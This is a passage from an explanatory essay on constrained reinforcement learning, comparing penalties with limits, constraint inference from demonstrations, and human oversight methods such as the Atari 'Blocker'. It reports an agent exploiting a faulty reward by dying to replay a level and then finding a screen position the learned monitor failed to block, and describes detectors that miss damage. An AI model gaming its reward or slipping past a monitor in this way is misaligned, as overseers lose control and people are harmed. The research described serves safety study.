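$$0.25\times 5\% + 0.75\times 1\% = 2\%, \qquad 0.25\times 10 + 0.75\times 9 = 9.25$$

No penalty makes this mix the only best choice. At w = 25, the middle and side aisles both score 8.75, so every mix of the two is equally good, including always taking the middle aisle. At any other penalty, one of the two scores higher, and the robot does best by never taking the other.

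The 2% limit implies a value for preventing an accident, although the engineers who wrote it never chose one. If they relaxed the limit to 3%, the robot could earn 0.25 more points. By keeping it at 2%, they act as if preventing one accident were worth 0.25 ÷ 0.01 = 25 points. With a limit of 0.5%, the implied value would be 100 points. These values depend on which routes exist, and the engineers may not know the routes when they choose the limit.

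The penalty that a limit implies for an accident can also be wrong. Suppose the people in the warehouse would, on reflection, put the harm of an accident at 60 points. The side aisle is then worth 9 − 0.6 = 8.4, and the mix is worth 9.25 − 1.2 = 8.05, barely more than the outer wall. The robot takes the middle aisle on a quarter of its runs only because the limit allows it. A 1% limit would have been better, but the engineers could only have known this by weighing the harm of accidents against that of slow deliveries.

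A limit is less sensitive than a penalty to changes in the rewards. Suppose the company doubles its scores, so the routes earn 20, 18 and 16. A penalty of 40 used to select the side aisle. Now it selects the middle one, which scores 18 after the penalty, compared with 17.6 for the side aisle. The 2% limit still produces the same 25/75 mix. That is the right result if the company only changed its units. But if deliveries became twice as valuable, perhaps because the parcels now contain medicine, people might accept more risk, and somebody would have to reconsider the limit.

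Penalties and limits both require a list of the events that count as accidents and a way to detect them. A penalty also needs a size in units of reward, while a limit needs a tolerable accident rate. The rate is probably easier to choose in most workplaces because, as Ray and colleagues point out, engineering and risk management standards already state safety requirements as hazards to avoid. Choosing it still requires a judgement about what people will accept.

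### Letting the training algorithm find the price

Most algorithms for constrained RL search for the right penalty during training. They use a Lagrange multiplier λ, which is a penalty that rises when the policy exceeds the limit and falls when it is below the limit. For a single cost, the algorithm looks for the policy that maximises

$$\mathcal{L}(\pi,\lambda) = J_r(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_c(\pi) - d\big)$$

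and after each round of training it updates the multiplier:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(J_c(\pi) - d)\big)$$

Here J_r(π) is the expected return, J_c(π) is the expected cost, d is the threshold and η is a step size. If there are several limits, each has its own multiplier.

In the warehouse, with η = 100 and a limit of 2%, the multiplier λ starts at 0 and the robot takes the middle aisle. The risk there is 3 percentage points over the limit, so λ rises by 3 per round. After eight rounds λ is 24, and the middle aisle is still the better choice. After the ninth it is 27, and the robot switches to the side aisle, where the risk is 1 point under the limit. The multiplier then falls by 1 per round until it reaches 24, and the robot switches back. From then on, it takes the middle aisle in one round out of every four.

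That is exactly the best mix, but only as an average over time. If the engineers stop training and keep the current policy, they get a robot that always takes the middle aisle or one that always takes the side aisle. The middle-aisle robot far exceeds the limit, and the side-aisle robot is safer than the limit requires.

The same thing happens in harder problems. In *ReLOAD*, Moskovitz, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2023) trained a simulated figure to walk while keeping its height below a limit. Learning looked stable when they averaged several training runs, but in a single run the figure swung between walking normally and lying on the ground. To prevent this, they replace each gradient (the direction in which the algorithm adjusts the policy or the multiplier) with twice the current gradient minus the previous one. They proved that this makes the final policy settle on a solution if both the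 policy and the multiplier are updated this way.

Fixing the best multiplier as a penalty and training on the combined reward can fail to give the right policy, though it may seem simpler. Moskovitz and colleagues call this mistake the "scalarization fallacy". In the warehouse, the best multiplier is 25, so the middle aisle gives 10 − 25 × 0.03 = 9.25 and the side aisle gives 9 + 25 × 0.01 = 9.25. Both equal the highest reward that the limit allows, but because the aisles tie, the multiplier doesn't determine the right policy. The general reason is that an ordinary MDP always has an optimal policy without randomness, whereas a constrained MDP may need a random one. A fixed penalty works well mainly when the threshold is so strict or so loose that one consideration dominates.

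### Tasks that no single reward can express

Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, prove a similar result for a task in which an agent monitors two regions. It must spend at least a third of its time in each of regions 1 and 2, and as much of the rest as possible in region 0, which lies between them. From region 0 it must move to region 1 or 2 at the next step, and from either of those it can stay or return to region 0. The best policy is to choose between the two options by coin toss at every step, which gives each region a third of the time.

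Suppose the designer instead gives 1 point for each step in region 0, λ₁ points in region 1 and λ₂ points in region 2. If both weights are below 1, the agent returns to region 0 as often as it can, which is every other step, so it spends less than a third of its time in at least one of the other regions. If either weight is above 1, the agent stays forever in the region with the larger weight. If both weights are exactly 1, every policy earns the same. No choice of weights makes the coin-tossing policy the only optimal one.

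Calvo-Fullana and colleagues solve this by adding the multipliers to the state, so the policy can depend on them, and continuing to update them after training. Each multiplier records how far the agent has fallen behind on a region. When region 1 is overdue, its multiplier rises and the agent goes there. They prove that, under standard assumptions, the agent meets every limit in the long run and comes close to the best possible reward, even though it never settles on a fixed policy.

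In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024), Skalse and Abate ask whether a Markovian reward, which depends only on the current state and action, can reproduce a whole ranking of policies. One ranking they consider puts every policy that meets a threshold above every policy that misses it, and orders those that meet it by reward. They prove that if any Markovian reward reproduces a ranking based on several scores, then some fixed weighting of those scores does too. Showing that no fixed weighting works is therefore enough to show that no Markovian reward works.

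The routes show how such a proof works. Under a 2% limit, the 25/75 mix should rank above the side aisle, because both are within the limit and the mix earns more. This requires 9.25 − 0.02w > 9 − 0.01w, so the penalty w must be below 25. The middle aisle should rank below the outer wall, because only the outer wall meets the limit. This requires 10 − 0.05w < 8, so w must also be above 40, which is impossible. Skalse and Abate prove that the same conflict arises for any such ranking, except in trivial cases where every policy meets the limit, no policy can meet it, or the two scores already order all policies the same way.

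A similar result holds for attitudes to risk. Someone may prefer a guaranteed 5 points to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble averages 5.5. Economists model this preference by applying a curved function, such as a logarithm, to the total. Skalse and Abate prove that, for discount factors of 0.5 or more, no Markovian reward can in general build such a curve into the return.

Another approach starts with a set of acceptable policies. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, ask when some reward can make every acceptable policy optimal and every other policy worse. Suppose a robot makes an outward and a return trip, can take the left or right corridor each time, and should use each corridor once to spread the wear on the floor. If the state doesn't record which corridor the robot took on the way out, the reward for the return trip can't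 depend on it. The total rewards for left-right and right-left then add up to the same amount as those for left-left and right-right. If both acceptable plans earn the maximum, both unacceptable plans must earn it too.

The reward cannot single out the two acceptable plans in this case, but two limits can if the plans involve no randomness. The limits are that the robot may use each corridor at most once per run on average. However, a robot that tosses a coin to choose a corridor before each trip would also meet both limits, and it would repeat a corridor half the time.

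Abel and colleagues also wrote a fast algorithm that finds a suitable reward or reports that none exists. They ran it on random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, most with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting they tried, some sets had no suitable reward, and the share without one grew as the acceptable policies differed more from each other.

Reversibility is a clearer case for safe exploration. The instruction that the robot must always be able to return to its starting point concerns what it could do rather than what it does. Skalse and Abate prove that an ordinary reward can express this instruction in any one known environment, but that no single reward can express it in every environment. To write the reward for one environment, the designer would have to list all the states from which the robot can return, which requires a map of the environment that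 a learning agent usually doesn't have. The designer can instead require the ability to return as a limit without making this list, although the agent still has to work out which states it can return from.

Limits and rewards differ in form, but the practical difference can be small. Skalse and Abate note that if the designer wants one particular policy with no randomness, some Markovian reward makes it optimal. In the warehouse, a penalty of 50 yields only 0.25 points less than the best mix, and many managers would prefer a robot that behaves the same way every day. Skalse and Abate focus on rankings because training rarely finds the best policy in a complex environment, so the reward also has to put imperfect policies in the right order. Designers can sometimes avoid the limitations established by the proofs by adding memory to the state. If the robot's state records which corridor it took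 on the way out, a simple reward for switching corridors is enough.

A fixed penalty may miss the best solution even when the robot must use the same route every day. Suppose a fourth route earns 9.1 with a 2% risk. Under a 2% limit, it is the best choice. But it beats the side aisle only if the penalty is below 10 and the middle aisle only if the penalty is above 30, so no penalty selects it. *Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) makes the same point about neural networks in general. A fixed penalty can miss solutions that a constrained method can find, and the designer can't tell whether this will happen without largely solving the constrained problem first.

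### The work of tuning penalties

The best evidence that limits save work comes from Roy, Girgis and colleagues' *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2022). They had video game characters in mind, and trained agents to reach a goal in a simulated arena. The agent had to look at a visible marker 90% of the time, stay off lava 99% of the time and avoid running out of energy 99% of the time. To see how well penalties could enforce these limits, they tried seven sizes for each penalty, from 0.1 to 10 times the scale of the main reward, and trained an agent for 3 million steps on every combination.

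| Requirements | Training runs | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Look at the marker | 7 | All met the requirement, and many also did well at the task |
| Look at the marker, stay off lava | 49 | 2 met both requirements and did well at the task |
| Look at the marker, stay off lava, keep enough energy | 343 | None met all three and did well at the task |

Some decline is unavoidable when several penalties have to be right at once. If a third of the values worked for each penalty independently, about 13 of the 343 combinations would succeed. The real result was worse, probably because the requirements interfere with each other and with the task. Staying off lava, for example, often means taking a longer route.

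The experiment's design somewhat favours limits. Roy and colleagues stated the requirements as frequencies, the form that limits take, and then tested whether penalties could reproduce them. A designer who already knew the right penalty for a step in lava would not need to search for it. The grid of seven values is also coarse, and Roy and colleagues accept that expert knowledge or a better search could reduce the work. Still, designers rarely know the right penalties, and each attempt requires a full training run.

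Roy and colleagues instead let the designer state directly how often the agent may do something. Each cost function is an indicator, which is 1 when the agent does a certain thing and 0 when it doesn't. The average cost is then the share of time the agent spends doing it, so the threshold is a percentage. With other kinds of cost, designers may not know what threshold is reasonable. Roy and colleagues mention one group that had to train an agent without constraints first to see what range of costs to expect.

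A designer can also easily require the opposite behaviour by swapping an indicator's 0s and 1s. With rewards, changing a penalty into a bonus can have side effects. An agent that receives a bonus at every step may delay finishing to collect more, while one that receives a penalty at every step may try to end the episode early. But an indicator gives every violation the same weight. If brushing against a shelf and knocking it over both count as 1, the designer has to write separate limits for them, and so still has to judge how serious each one is.

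Roy and colleagues used Lagrange multipliers to meet the stated frequencies, which also took work. In one test they set an impossible requirement, never to touch the ground, and replaced it with a possible one after 7.5 million steps. By then the multiplier had grown so large that learning collapsed. They prevented this by rescaling the multipliers so that they and the weight on the reward always add up to 1. In another test the agent could meet each of five requirements separately, but when all five applied at once, it met them without reaching the goal. They solved this by adding a sixth requirement, that the agent reach its goal in 99% of episodes, and letting its multiplier also strengthen the main reward. The agent then met all the limits and completed the task.

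Ramirez and colleagues compare penalties with limits outside RL, on the task of training a neural network with at least half of its parameters set to zero. A search over penalties took seven training runs to get within one percentage point of that target without overshooting it. A constrained method can do it in one run. They argue that a limit sets the level directly, while a penalty sets a trade-off and leaves the resulting level to chance. They also note that penalties may suit mild preferences better, and that a model that meets its limits on the training data can still break them on new data.

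Ishihara, Takasugi and colleagues (2025), in *Constraints as Rewards*, went further and removed the reward altogether. They wanted a robot with six telescopic legs to stand up from any starting position. They required each joint to end within a thousandth of a radian or a metre of its target, and the body to end up level. They also prohibited falling over, touching the floor with the body and swinging a leg faster than 2 radians per second. The robot learned to stand up in simulation, and the policy worked on the real machine without further training. Five handwritten rewards all failed to get it into the target position.

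Ishihara and colleagues don't claim that no reward could have worked. The comparison was also somewhat uneven, because the handwritten rewards scored only the joints' positions and speeds and whether the robot fell, while the limits also covered the body's tilt and its contact with the floor. The limits' success supports the idea that limits save work. But these limits defined the entire task, and the designers had to know exactly what standing up should look like, which weakens the argument that limits are easier because they contain only prohibitions.

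*Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) extends the same approach to the training of large models. Designers again state how often a behaviour may occur, and multipliers enforce that limit. The underlying method, GRPO, is common in training language models. It has the model answer the same prompt several times and scores each answer by how many standard deviations its reward is above or below the group's average.

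Girgis and colleagues found that this scoring can distort the multipliers. Suppose the reward varies between answers with a standard deviation of 3, and one answer in ten violates a limit, which gives the cost a standard deviation of 0.3. If the algorithm adds reward and cost together before scoring, differences in reward count ten times as much as differences in cost, even when their weights are equal. Raising one multiplier also changes the scale of the combined score, which changes the influence of every other term. They instead score the reward and each cost separately, then apply the multipliers. This no longer optimises exactly the original formula, but training became more stable. On a small grid world, a driving benchmark and a mathematics task, the models kept closer to the stated limits and did the task at least as well as before. The error they corrected is a technical one, unrelated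 to human values, but it could have made a model unsafe even if its limits were well specified.

### Damage that the detector misses

Automatic tuning can only work with the events that the cost function records. Suppose warehouse staff leave charging cables across the middle aisle, and the robot detects accidents with a bumper that registers collisions. Of the 5% accident risk in that aisle, 4 percentage points come from the robot cutting a cable, which the bumper doesn't register. The recorded risks are therefore 1% in the middle aisle, 1% in the side aisle and 0% along the outer wall.

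With a penalty of w per recorded accident, the middle aisle scores 10 − 0.01w. This beats the side aisle at every penalty and the outer wall at every penalty below 200. All penalties from 25 to 100, which used to select the side aisle, now select the middle one. The middle aisle also appears to be well within a 2% limit, so the multiplier stays at zero and the robot takes that aisle on every run. The true accident risk is 5% under both methods.

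Stricter settings don't help much. If the engineers cut the limit to 0.5%, the robot splits its runs equally between the middle aisle and the outer wall, and its true risk is still 2.5%. A limit of zero or a penalty above 200 would keep the robot out of the middle aisle, but only because the bumper records some collisions there. If it recorded none, neither setting would make any difference.

To correct the fault, somebody has to realise that the robot cuts cables and decide that this counts as damage. That task is the same whether they then add cut cables to a penalty or to a limit. But a limit makes the fault easier to expose because, as Ramirez and colleagues argue in their case for constraints, a stated limit is a claim that people can check and dispute. If the company announces that at most 2% of runs end in an accident, an electrician who replaces a cable after every twenty-fifth run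 can show that the claim is false. The electrician could not contradict a penalty of 50 points, because a penalty is not a claim about how often accidents happen.

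## Learning the limits from people

People respect many limits that they could not list. Warehouse staff who push carts by hand probably steer round the charging cables without thinking, even though no engineer has put the cables in a cost function. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025) gives the example of an off-road vehicle that must avoid ground that would flip it over. An experienced driver can recognise such ground, but it is hard to write a function that identifies it precisely, and the paper compares this difficulty to that of designing a reward.

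Researchers have therefore looked for ways to get limits from people without asking anyone to write them down. A program can learn from the behaviour of people who respect the limits, a person can watch the agent and stop it, or a person can judge hypothetical behaviour that a program generates.

### Inferring limits from behaviour

Constraint inference means working out unstated limits from the behaviour of people or experts who respect them. It grew out of inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function that would explain observed behaviour. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists autonomous driving, robot control and sports analytics among the applications of constraint inference.

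The basic procedure is easiest to follow in the version by Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The engineers supply a reward function and a model of the environment that leaves out the unknown limits. The method assumes that people usually choose routes with a high reward but sometimes choose worse ones:

$$P(\xi \mid C) = \frac{e^{R(\xi)}}{Z(C)} \ \text{ if route } \xi \text{ breaks no limit in } C, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

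R(ξ) is the reward for route ξ, C is a set of limits, and Z(C) is the sum of e^R over all routes that C permits. Adding a limit removes routes from that sum, which makes the remaining routes more likely. The limit that best explains the behaviour removes the most probability without forbidding anything a person did.

Suppose the engineers record ten trips by staff with carts. The middle aisle is worth 10 points, the side aisle 9 and the outer wall 8, as before. With no limits, the formula predicts that staff would take the middle aisle on 67% of trips, the side aisle on 24% and the outer wall on 9%. They actually take the side aisle seven times, the outer wall three times and the middle aisle never. If there were no limits, the chance of ten trips without the middle aisle would be about 1 in 57,000. If the middle aisle is off limits, the formula predicts 73% for the side aisle and 27% for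 the outer wall, which is close to what the staff did. The program therefore infers a ban on the middle aisle, and the robot will avoid the cables that its engineers forgot.

The same reasoning misses limits that people have little reason to break. Suppose there is also a long detour past the fire exit, worth only 3 points. The formula predicts that staff would take it on about 6 trips in 10,000 even if nobody minded, so its absence from ten trips is almost no evidence that it is off limits. Scobee and Sastry saw this in a simulated grid, where their program failed to find a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left because agents rarely had a reason to make that move.

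If the program can choose any limits at all, the ones that best explain what people did will always forbid everything nobody did. The robot would then have to stay on the exact patches of floor that a cart had crossed. To prevent this, Scobee and Sastry consider only simple limits, such as a ban on a single state or action. The program adds them one at a time, starting with the one that removes the most probability, and stops when another limit would hardly improve the fit. Somebody has to choose the stopping point, and if the program stops too late, it adds limits that don't really exist.

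In a test of the method, 16 volunteers walked across a floor with an obstacle on it. The reward function came from earlier recordings of people crossing the same floor without the obstacle. The program correctly inferred that something was in the middle of the floor, but it also marked three free squares as forbidden. The method requires every demonstration to respect the limits, so in the warehouse, it would miss the ban on the middle aisle if one member of staff cut through it even once.

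### Why the same behaviour has several explanations

The staff may have avoided the middle aisle for some other reason. Suppose the aisle is allowed but draughty, so staff value it at 6 points rather than 10. They would take it on only 3.5% of trips, and ten trips without it would not be surprising. The program infers a ban because the engineers set the aisle's value at 10 in the reward function. With a different reward function, it would explain the same ten trips without any limit.

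More demonstrations of the same task will not always identify the right limit. Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023) point out in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* that if two possible limits differ only in states the expert never visits, the demonstrations give no reason to prefer one to the other. Inverse RL has the same problem with rewards, since a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal and is therefore consistent with any behaviour.

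A wrong explanation matters only when the task changes, because until then the robot avoids the aisle either way. If an urgent delivery of medicine makes the short route worth 20 points more, a robot that has learned a dislike of draughts rather than a ban will take the middle aisle.

### Constraint inference as reward inference

Many methods for constraint inference run three searches, one inside another. The innermost search finds the best policy for a given penalty. The middle one adjusts the multiplier λ that sets the size of the penalty, and the outermost one changes the cost function until the expert's behaviour compares as well as possible with the best alternative:

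$$\max_{c}\ \max_{\lambda>0}\ \min_{\pi}\ \big[J(\pi_E,\, r-\lambda c) - J(\pi,\, r-\lambda c)\big]$$

Here π_E is the expert's policy, r is the known reward for the task, c is the cost function, and J(π, f) is the expected total of f when the agent follows π.

Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth (2024), in *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that the middle search is unnecessary for a broad class of cost functions. The main condition is that multiplying any cost function in the class by a positive number gives another one in the class. A cost of 0.05 with a multiplier of 22 takes 1.1 points off a route, and so does a cost of 1.1 with a multiplier of 1. The program can therefore learn the product of the two directly:

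$$\max_{c}\ \min_{\pi}\ \big[J(\pi_E,\, r-c) - J(\pi,\, r-c)\big]$$

This is inverse RL with part of the reward already known. The condition rules out cost functions with a fixed maximum, including the common kind that scores each action between 0 and 1.

Hugessen and colleagues compared the simpler search with a standard three-search method on five simulated robots, most of which had to stay out of part of their track. They summarised each result with four statistics. After some adjustments to stabilise learning, robots trained with the simpler search earned significantly more reward before the first violation on all four statistics, and had significantly fewer runs with a violation on three of them. The two methods used different RL algorithms, which may explain some of the gap, and results varied a lot between training runs. Hugessen and colleagues conclude only that reward inference can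 compete with the more complicated methods.

The theorem gives some support to the claim that learning limits is as hard as learning rewards. If engineers know the reward for the task, a program for learning rewards can also learn limits, so learning limits is computationally no harder. It is just as hard when the known reward is zero everywhere and costs can be negative, because the cost function then has to explain everything the expert does, which is ordinary reward inference. How much easier it is to learn limits therefore depends on how much of the expert's behaviour the known reward explains. For example, a reward for speed explains most of what a courier does but much less of what a nurse does.

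The theorem does not establish how much people must know. In both cases, the person contributes by behaving well while somebody records it.

*Lane-Following with Simple ICRL*, by the same group, gives an example where a simple known reward helped. The researchers trained a small robot car to drive round a track in the right-hand lane, rewarding it for speed and having the program learn the lane rule from demonstrations. This car drove well, and on the larger track it spent nearly twice as much time in the right lane as a car trained on speed alone. Two other cars, one trained on a reward learned entirely from demonstrations and the other on a reward designed by people, mostly stayed in the lane and left it less often than the first car, but they hardly moved. The demonstrator was a program with access to the exact position of the lane, so the test shows little about learning from human drivers.

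### Penalties that stop working

*Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examines what engineers lose by learning a penalty instead of an explicit limit. It first compares how much data each needs in the original environment. The upper bound on the number of samples is 1/(1 − γ)² times as large for limits, which is 10,000 times at a discount factor of 0.99. The extra samples are used to estimate which of the actions the expert avoided would have earned more reward, since a limit must forbid those actions. The gap in practice may be much smaller, because the comparison is between two upper bounds.

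The penalty can fail when the environment changes. In an example from Yue and colleagues, an unsafe path earns 2 points and a safe one earns 1, and the expert takes the safe path. A penalty of 1.1 on the unsafe path explains this choice, since it reduces that path's score to 0.9. But if the unsafe path earns 2.1 in a new environment and the safe one earns 0.9, the same penalty leaves the unsafe path with a score of 1.0, so the agent takes it. An agent that had learned never to enter the unsafe state would still avoid it, however much the path earned.

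That guarantee applies only to hard limits, which forbid a state or action altogether, and only where the same states and actions are unsafe in both environments. If the threshold is above zero, the agent may visit the unsafe state occasionally, and a change in how the environment works can make the learned costs too lenient. Yue and colleagues argue that learned costs still do better than penalties in this case because changes in the reward don't affect them.

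They also compared the two methods in four small grid worlds. The reward for reaching the goal was 1 in the original grids and between 2 and 15 in the new ones, where the agent's moves also went astray twice as often. Penalties were quicker to learn but led to unsafe policies in the new grids. With learned limits, the agent stayed safe and earned about as much as the expert. The test favoured limits, because raising the reward is the kind of change that a fixed penalty handles worst.

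A learned limit can depend on the machine as well as on what people want. A program that watches careful drivers may forbid crashes and also any combination of speed and distance at which the drivers' brakes could no longer prevent one. Engineers call the set of states from which failure is unavoidable a backward reachable tube, and *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* argues that such programs learn this set. A limit learned from drivers with good brakes would therefore let a vehicle with worn brakes get too close to a wall.

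### Learning from several tasks

Engineers can learn more about limits by watching people do several tasks, since staff who fetch parcels and staff who sweep the floor both avoid the cables. However, Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2024) prove in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* that a single shared penalty may not explain how people behave in both tasks.

In the warehouse, a 2% limit on accidents leads to the same mix of middle and side aisles whether the robot carries ordinary parcels or medicine worth twice as much. A penalty makes that mix optimal for parcels only if it takes exactly 1 point more from the middle aisle than from the side aisle. For medicine, the difference must be exactly 2 points, so no single penalty works for both.

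Kim and colleagues avoid this problem by learning one cost function for all tasks and giving each task its own multiplier. They tested this on a simulated four-legged robot in a maze. The robot could walk through the walls, but each step inside a wall counted as a violation, and the program had to infer the walls' locations from expert demonstrations of ten tasks with different starting points and goals. When it learned from one task, it added so many imaginary walls that the robot could not have completed more than half of the ten tasks. Learning from each task separately and averaging the results also failed. When the program learned from all ten tasks together, it recovered the walls approximately, and the robot matched the experts in both reward and safety.

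The robot was tested on the same ten tasks that the program had learned from. For unseen tasks, Kim and colleagues rely on proofs. To identify a cost function exactly, their method may need as many different expert policies as there are state-action pairs, or 400 in a grid with 100 squares and four moves. They also prove the more practical result that, after enough tasks, the learned limits keep new tasks safe on average if those tasks come from the same distribution as the old ones.

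Lindner and colleagues did test new tasks, and their method doesn't require knowing what reward the demonstrators were pursuing. It works because any random mixture of safe policies is also safe, since the expected costs of a mixture are averages of the costs of its parts. Suppose one driver averages 0.02 shelf contacts per run and no near misses, and another averages no shelf contacts and 0.01 near misses. If both drivers are within the limits, a robot that averages 0.01 contacts and 0.005 near misses must be too, whatever the limits are. The safe region consists of every policy whose averages match those of some mixture of the demonstrations.

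Lindner and colleagues prove that this is the largest region that the demonstrations alone can guarantee to be safe. It can be very restrictive. In the example, it excludes a robot that never touches a shelf or has a near miss, because no mixture of the two drivers achieves that and the program has not been told that contacts are bad. Kim and colleagues criticise the method for this, arguing that an agent limited to mixtures of past behaviour can't generalise in any meaningful way and may do very badly at a new task.

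Lindner and colleagues' method did better than that in experiments. They generated 100 random ten-by-ten grids, each with 20 goals and 10 squares that the agent could visit only a limited number of times. Their method gave safe policies when they moved the goals and when they changed how reliably the agent moved, while none of the methods based on inverse RL learned safe ones. In a driving simulator, the program learned from cars turning left and right at a crossroads, and then had to drive straight on. With about 200 demonstrations, it drove safely and earned a high reward. When it could not find a policy inside the safe region, it defaulted to waiting at the crossroads, which was safe but earned no reward. The cars trained with inverse RL usually avoided crashes but broke speed limits and drove too close to others, and they did so more often on the new task.

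Ray and colleagues conjecture that limits are easier than rewards to learn and to transfer between tasks. These results support the claim about transfer, since learned limits seem to transfer better than learned penalties. The evidence on ease of learning is mixed because limits did well in the lane-following test but needed more data in the analysis by Yue and colleagues.

In all the transfer experiments, though, the demonstrators were programs that the researchers had optimised under the true limits. People break speed limits and take shortcuts, and a program that learns from them may treat this as allowed. The researchers also chose the learning program's inputs, which in the driving test included whether the car had crashed or left the road. A warehouse program with no input for cables can learn to avoid the middle aisle, but it can't adjust when somebody moves the cables to the side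 aisle.

### Stopping the agent before it acts

Demonstrations show what people do, so they contain few examples of the mistakes that a learning agent makes. A person watching the agent can respond to those mistakes directly. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) trained agents to play three Atari games. The games ran slowly, and a person saw each action before it took effect. If the action was catastrophic, meaning unacceptable even at the start of training, the person replaced it with a safe one and the agent received a penalty.

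The person did this for about four and a half hours. Saunders and colleagues then trained a neural network, the Blocker, to imitate the person's decisions. They set a low threshold for blocking an action, since a false alarm did much less harm than a missed catastrophe. The Blocker then replaced the person, and the game ran at normal speed for another 12 to 24 hours.

Nothing in an Atari game is really a catastrophe, so the researchers chose an event in each game to treat as one. Agents without oversight caused more than 10,000 of these events in every game.

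| Game | Event treated as a catastrophe | Result with oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | The paddle goes near the bottom of the screen | No catastrophes |
| Space Invaders | The agent shoots its own defensive barriers | No catastrophes |
| Road Runner | The agent loses a life on the first level | Deaths fell from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame |

In Pong and Space Invaders, the agents also learned to play well. The Pong Blocker worked without changes on agents with different designs, including one that the researchers had trained to seek out the forbidden part of the screen. A limit learned from watching one agent can therefore protect others, at least when the limit is simple.

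Saunders and colleagues also tried giving agents a large penalty for catastrophes without blocking them. These agents continued to cause some catastrophes. In Pong, once the agent played well, it rarely went near the bottom of the screen, and further training gradually made it forget what it had learned about avoiding catastrophes. Its probability of taking a catastrophic action varied between one in a billion, which was appropriate, and 0.3. The Blocker does not have this problem because its training has finished and it keeps monitoring the agent.

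Road Runner was harder, partly because its reward function was faulty. An agent that died at the right moment could repeat part of the first level, where it earned more points than on the second. An early version of the Blocker prevented the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent discovered it could run along the top of the screen to the corner and wait there for the coyote that chases it. The Blocker's training data contained few positions like that, and it did not block the move. The death rate rose almost to the level of an agent with no oversight. The researchers then spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the 20,000 training examples and retrained the Blocker, which cut the death rate by a factor of 20.

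A learned limit can protect people from a bad reward, but the bad reward also drives the agent to look for gaps in the limit. The mistakes in the person's labels did little harm until the agent had a reason to exploit the gaps.

### The cost of watching

Saunders and colleagues estimated how much human time the method needs:

$$C = t_{\text{human}} \times \rho \times N_{\text{cat}}$$

C is the total time, t_human is the time a person spends on each observation, N_cat is the number of catastrophic examples the Blocker needs, and ρ is the number of observations the person must look at for each catastrophic one. In Pong, t_human was 0.8 seconds, N_cat was 120 and ρ was 166, so C was about 4.4 hours.

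Collecting examples takes longer if the agent is already careful. Once the Pong agent had learned to avoid the bottom of the screen, ρ rose to about 100,000. If the agent had started out that careful, the person would have needed about 110 days to collect the same 120 examples. For Montezuma's Revenge, a game with many rooms and ledges, Saunders and colleagues estimated that watching an agent until it had reached every ledge would take at least a year. They concluded that their version of the method would not scale to more complex environments.

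One proposal is to have the agent ask for a person only when it comes near something unfamiliar. Another is to have it look for catastrophes early in training, while the person is still watching. Both would save time, but the rule for when to ask must never miss a new kind of catastrophe, and searching for catastrophes is safe only if the person stops every one.

The experiments support the view that specifying limits takes less knowledge than specifying rewards. The overseer only had to see that something bad was about to happen and know an action that would prevent it, which did not require being good at the games. But Saunders and colleagues deliberately chose catastrophes that the agent could avoid at the last moment. Many failures have to be prevented earlier. A Pong player may lose a point because of a mistake hundreds of frames before, and someone overseeing a speeding vehicle has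 to understand its brakes well enough to intervene before it is too close to a wall to stop.

### Judging imagined behaviour

In the Atari experiments, people could label a catastrophic action only when the agent was about to take it. *Learning human objectives by evaluating hypothetical behaviours* (Leike and Reddy, 2019) describes a DeepMind method that collects the labels before the agent acts. It starts with a model that predicts the results of actions. The program uses this model to make up sequences of behaviour, a person scores each step, and a neural network learns to predict the scores. The agent starts acting only when the person is satisfied with the network's predictions, and it then uses the same model to plan ahead and avoid states with low scores.

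Random examples would waste the person's time, so the program searches for four kinds of behaviour:

- Behaviour whose score is uncertain. The program trains several networks and looks for sequences on which they disagree.
- Behaviour with a high predicted score, in case the network has mistaken something bad for something good.
- Behaviour with a low predicted score, which gives the network examples of unsafe states.
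- Behaviour unlike anything the person has already seen.

In one test, an agent had to reach a goal on a flat map without entering a trap. It started far from the trap during training but close to it in the final test. Earlier methods learned only from what the agent did during training, so they did not learn about the trap, and their agents crashed on most test runs. The method that generated hypothetical behaviour requested feedback on states in and around the trap. Its agent eventually stopped crashing and reached the goal in roughly 60–80% of tests. In a car-racing game, the method also earned considerably more reward than the alternatives and kept the car on the road better.

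A program simulated the person in both tests, so the scores were always consistent. Leike and Reddy also acknowledge that they used only simulations with fairly simple physics. The method depends on a model of the environment, which they suggest training on random behaviour or on safe demonstrations. Random behaviour can be dangerous outside a simulator, and safe demonstrations contain few accidents. If the warehouse model's training data contains no cut cables, the imagined robot will roll over cables without damaging them, and the person will have no reason to object.

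In this method, the person gives numerical rewards, not just labels of safe or unsafe. The program learns about unsafe states as part of learning the whole reward function, so the method removes the danger of exploration without reducing what has to be specified. With only two labels, the person would have less to do, but they would still have to recognise the harm in what they were shown.

### An overseer for catastrophes

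*Learning with Catastrophes* (2016), by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, combines imagined situations with yes-or-no judgements. It defines a catastrophe as an event so bad that people would not accept it even once, such as a self-driving car accelerating to 65 mph in a residential street and hitting a pedestrian. During training, an overseer can look at any record of observations and actions, real or invented, and decide whether it is catastrophic. The overseer cannot help during real episodes because there is no time to review each action.

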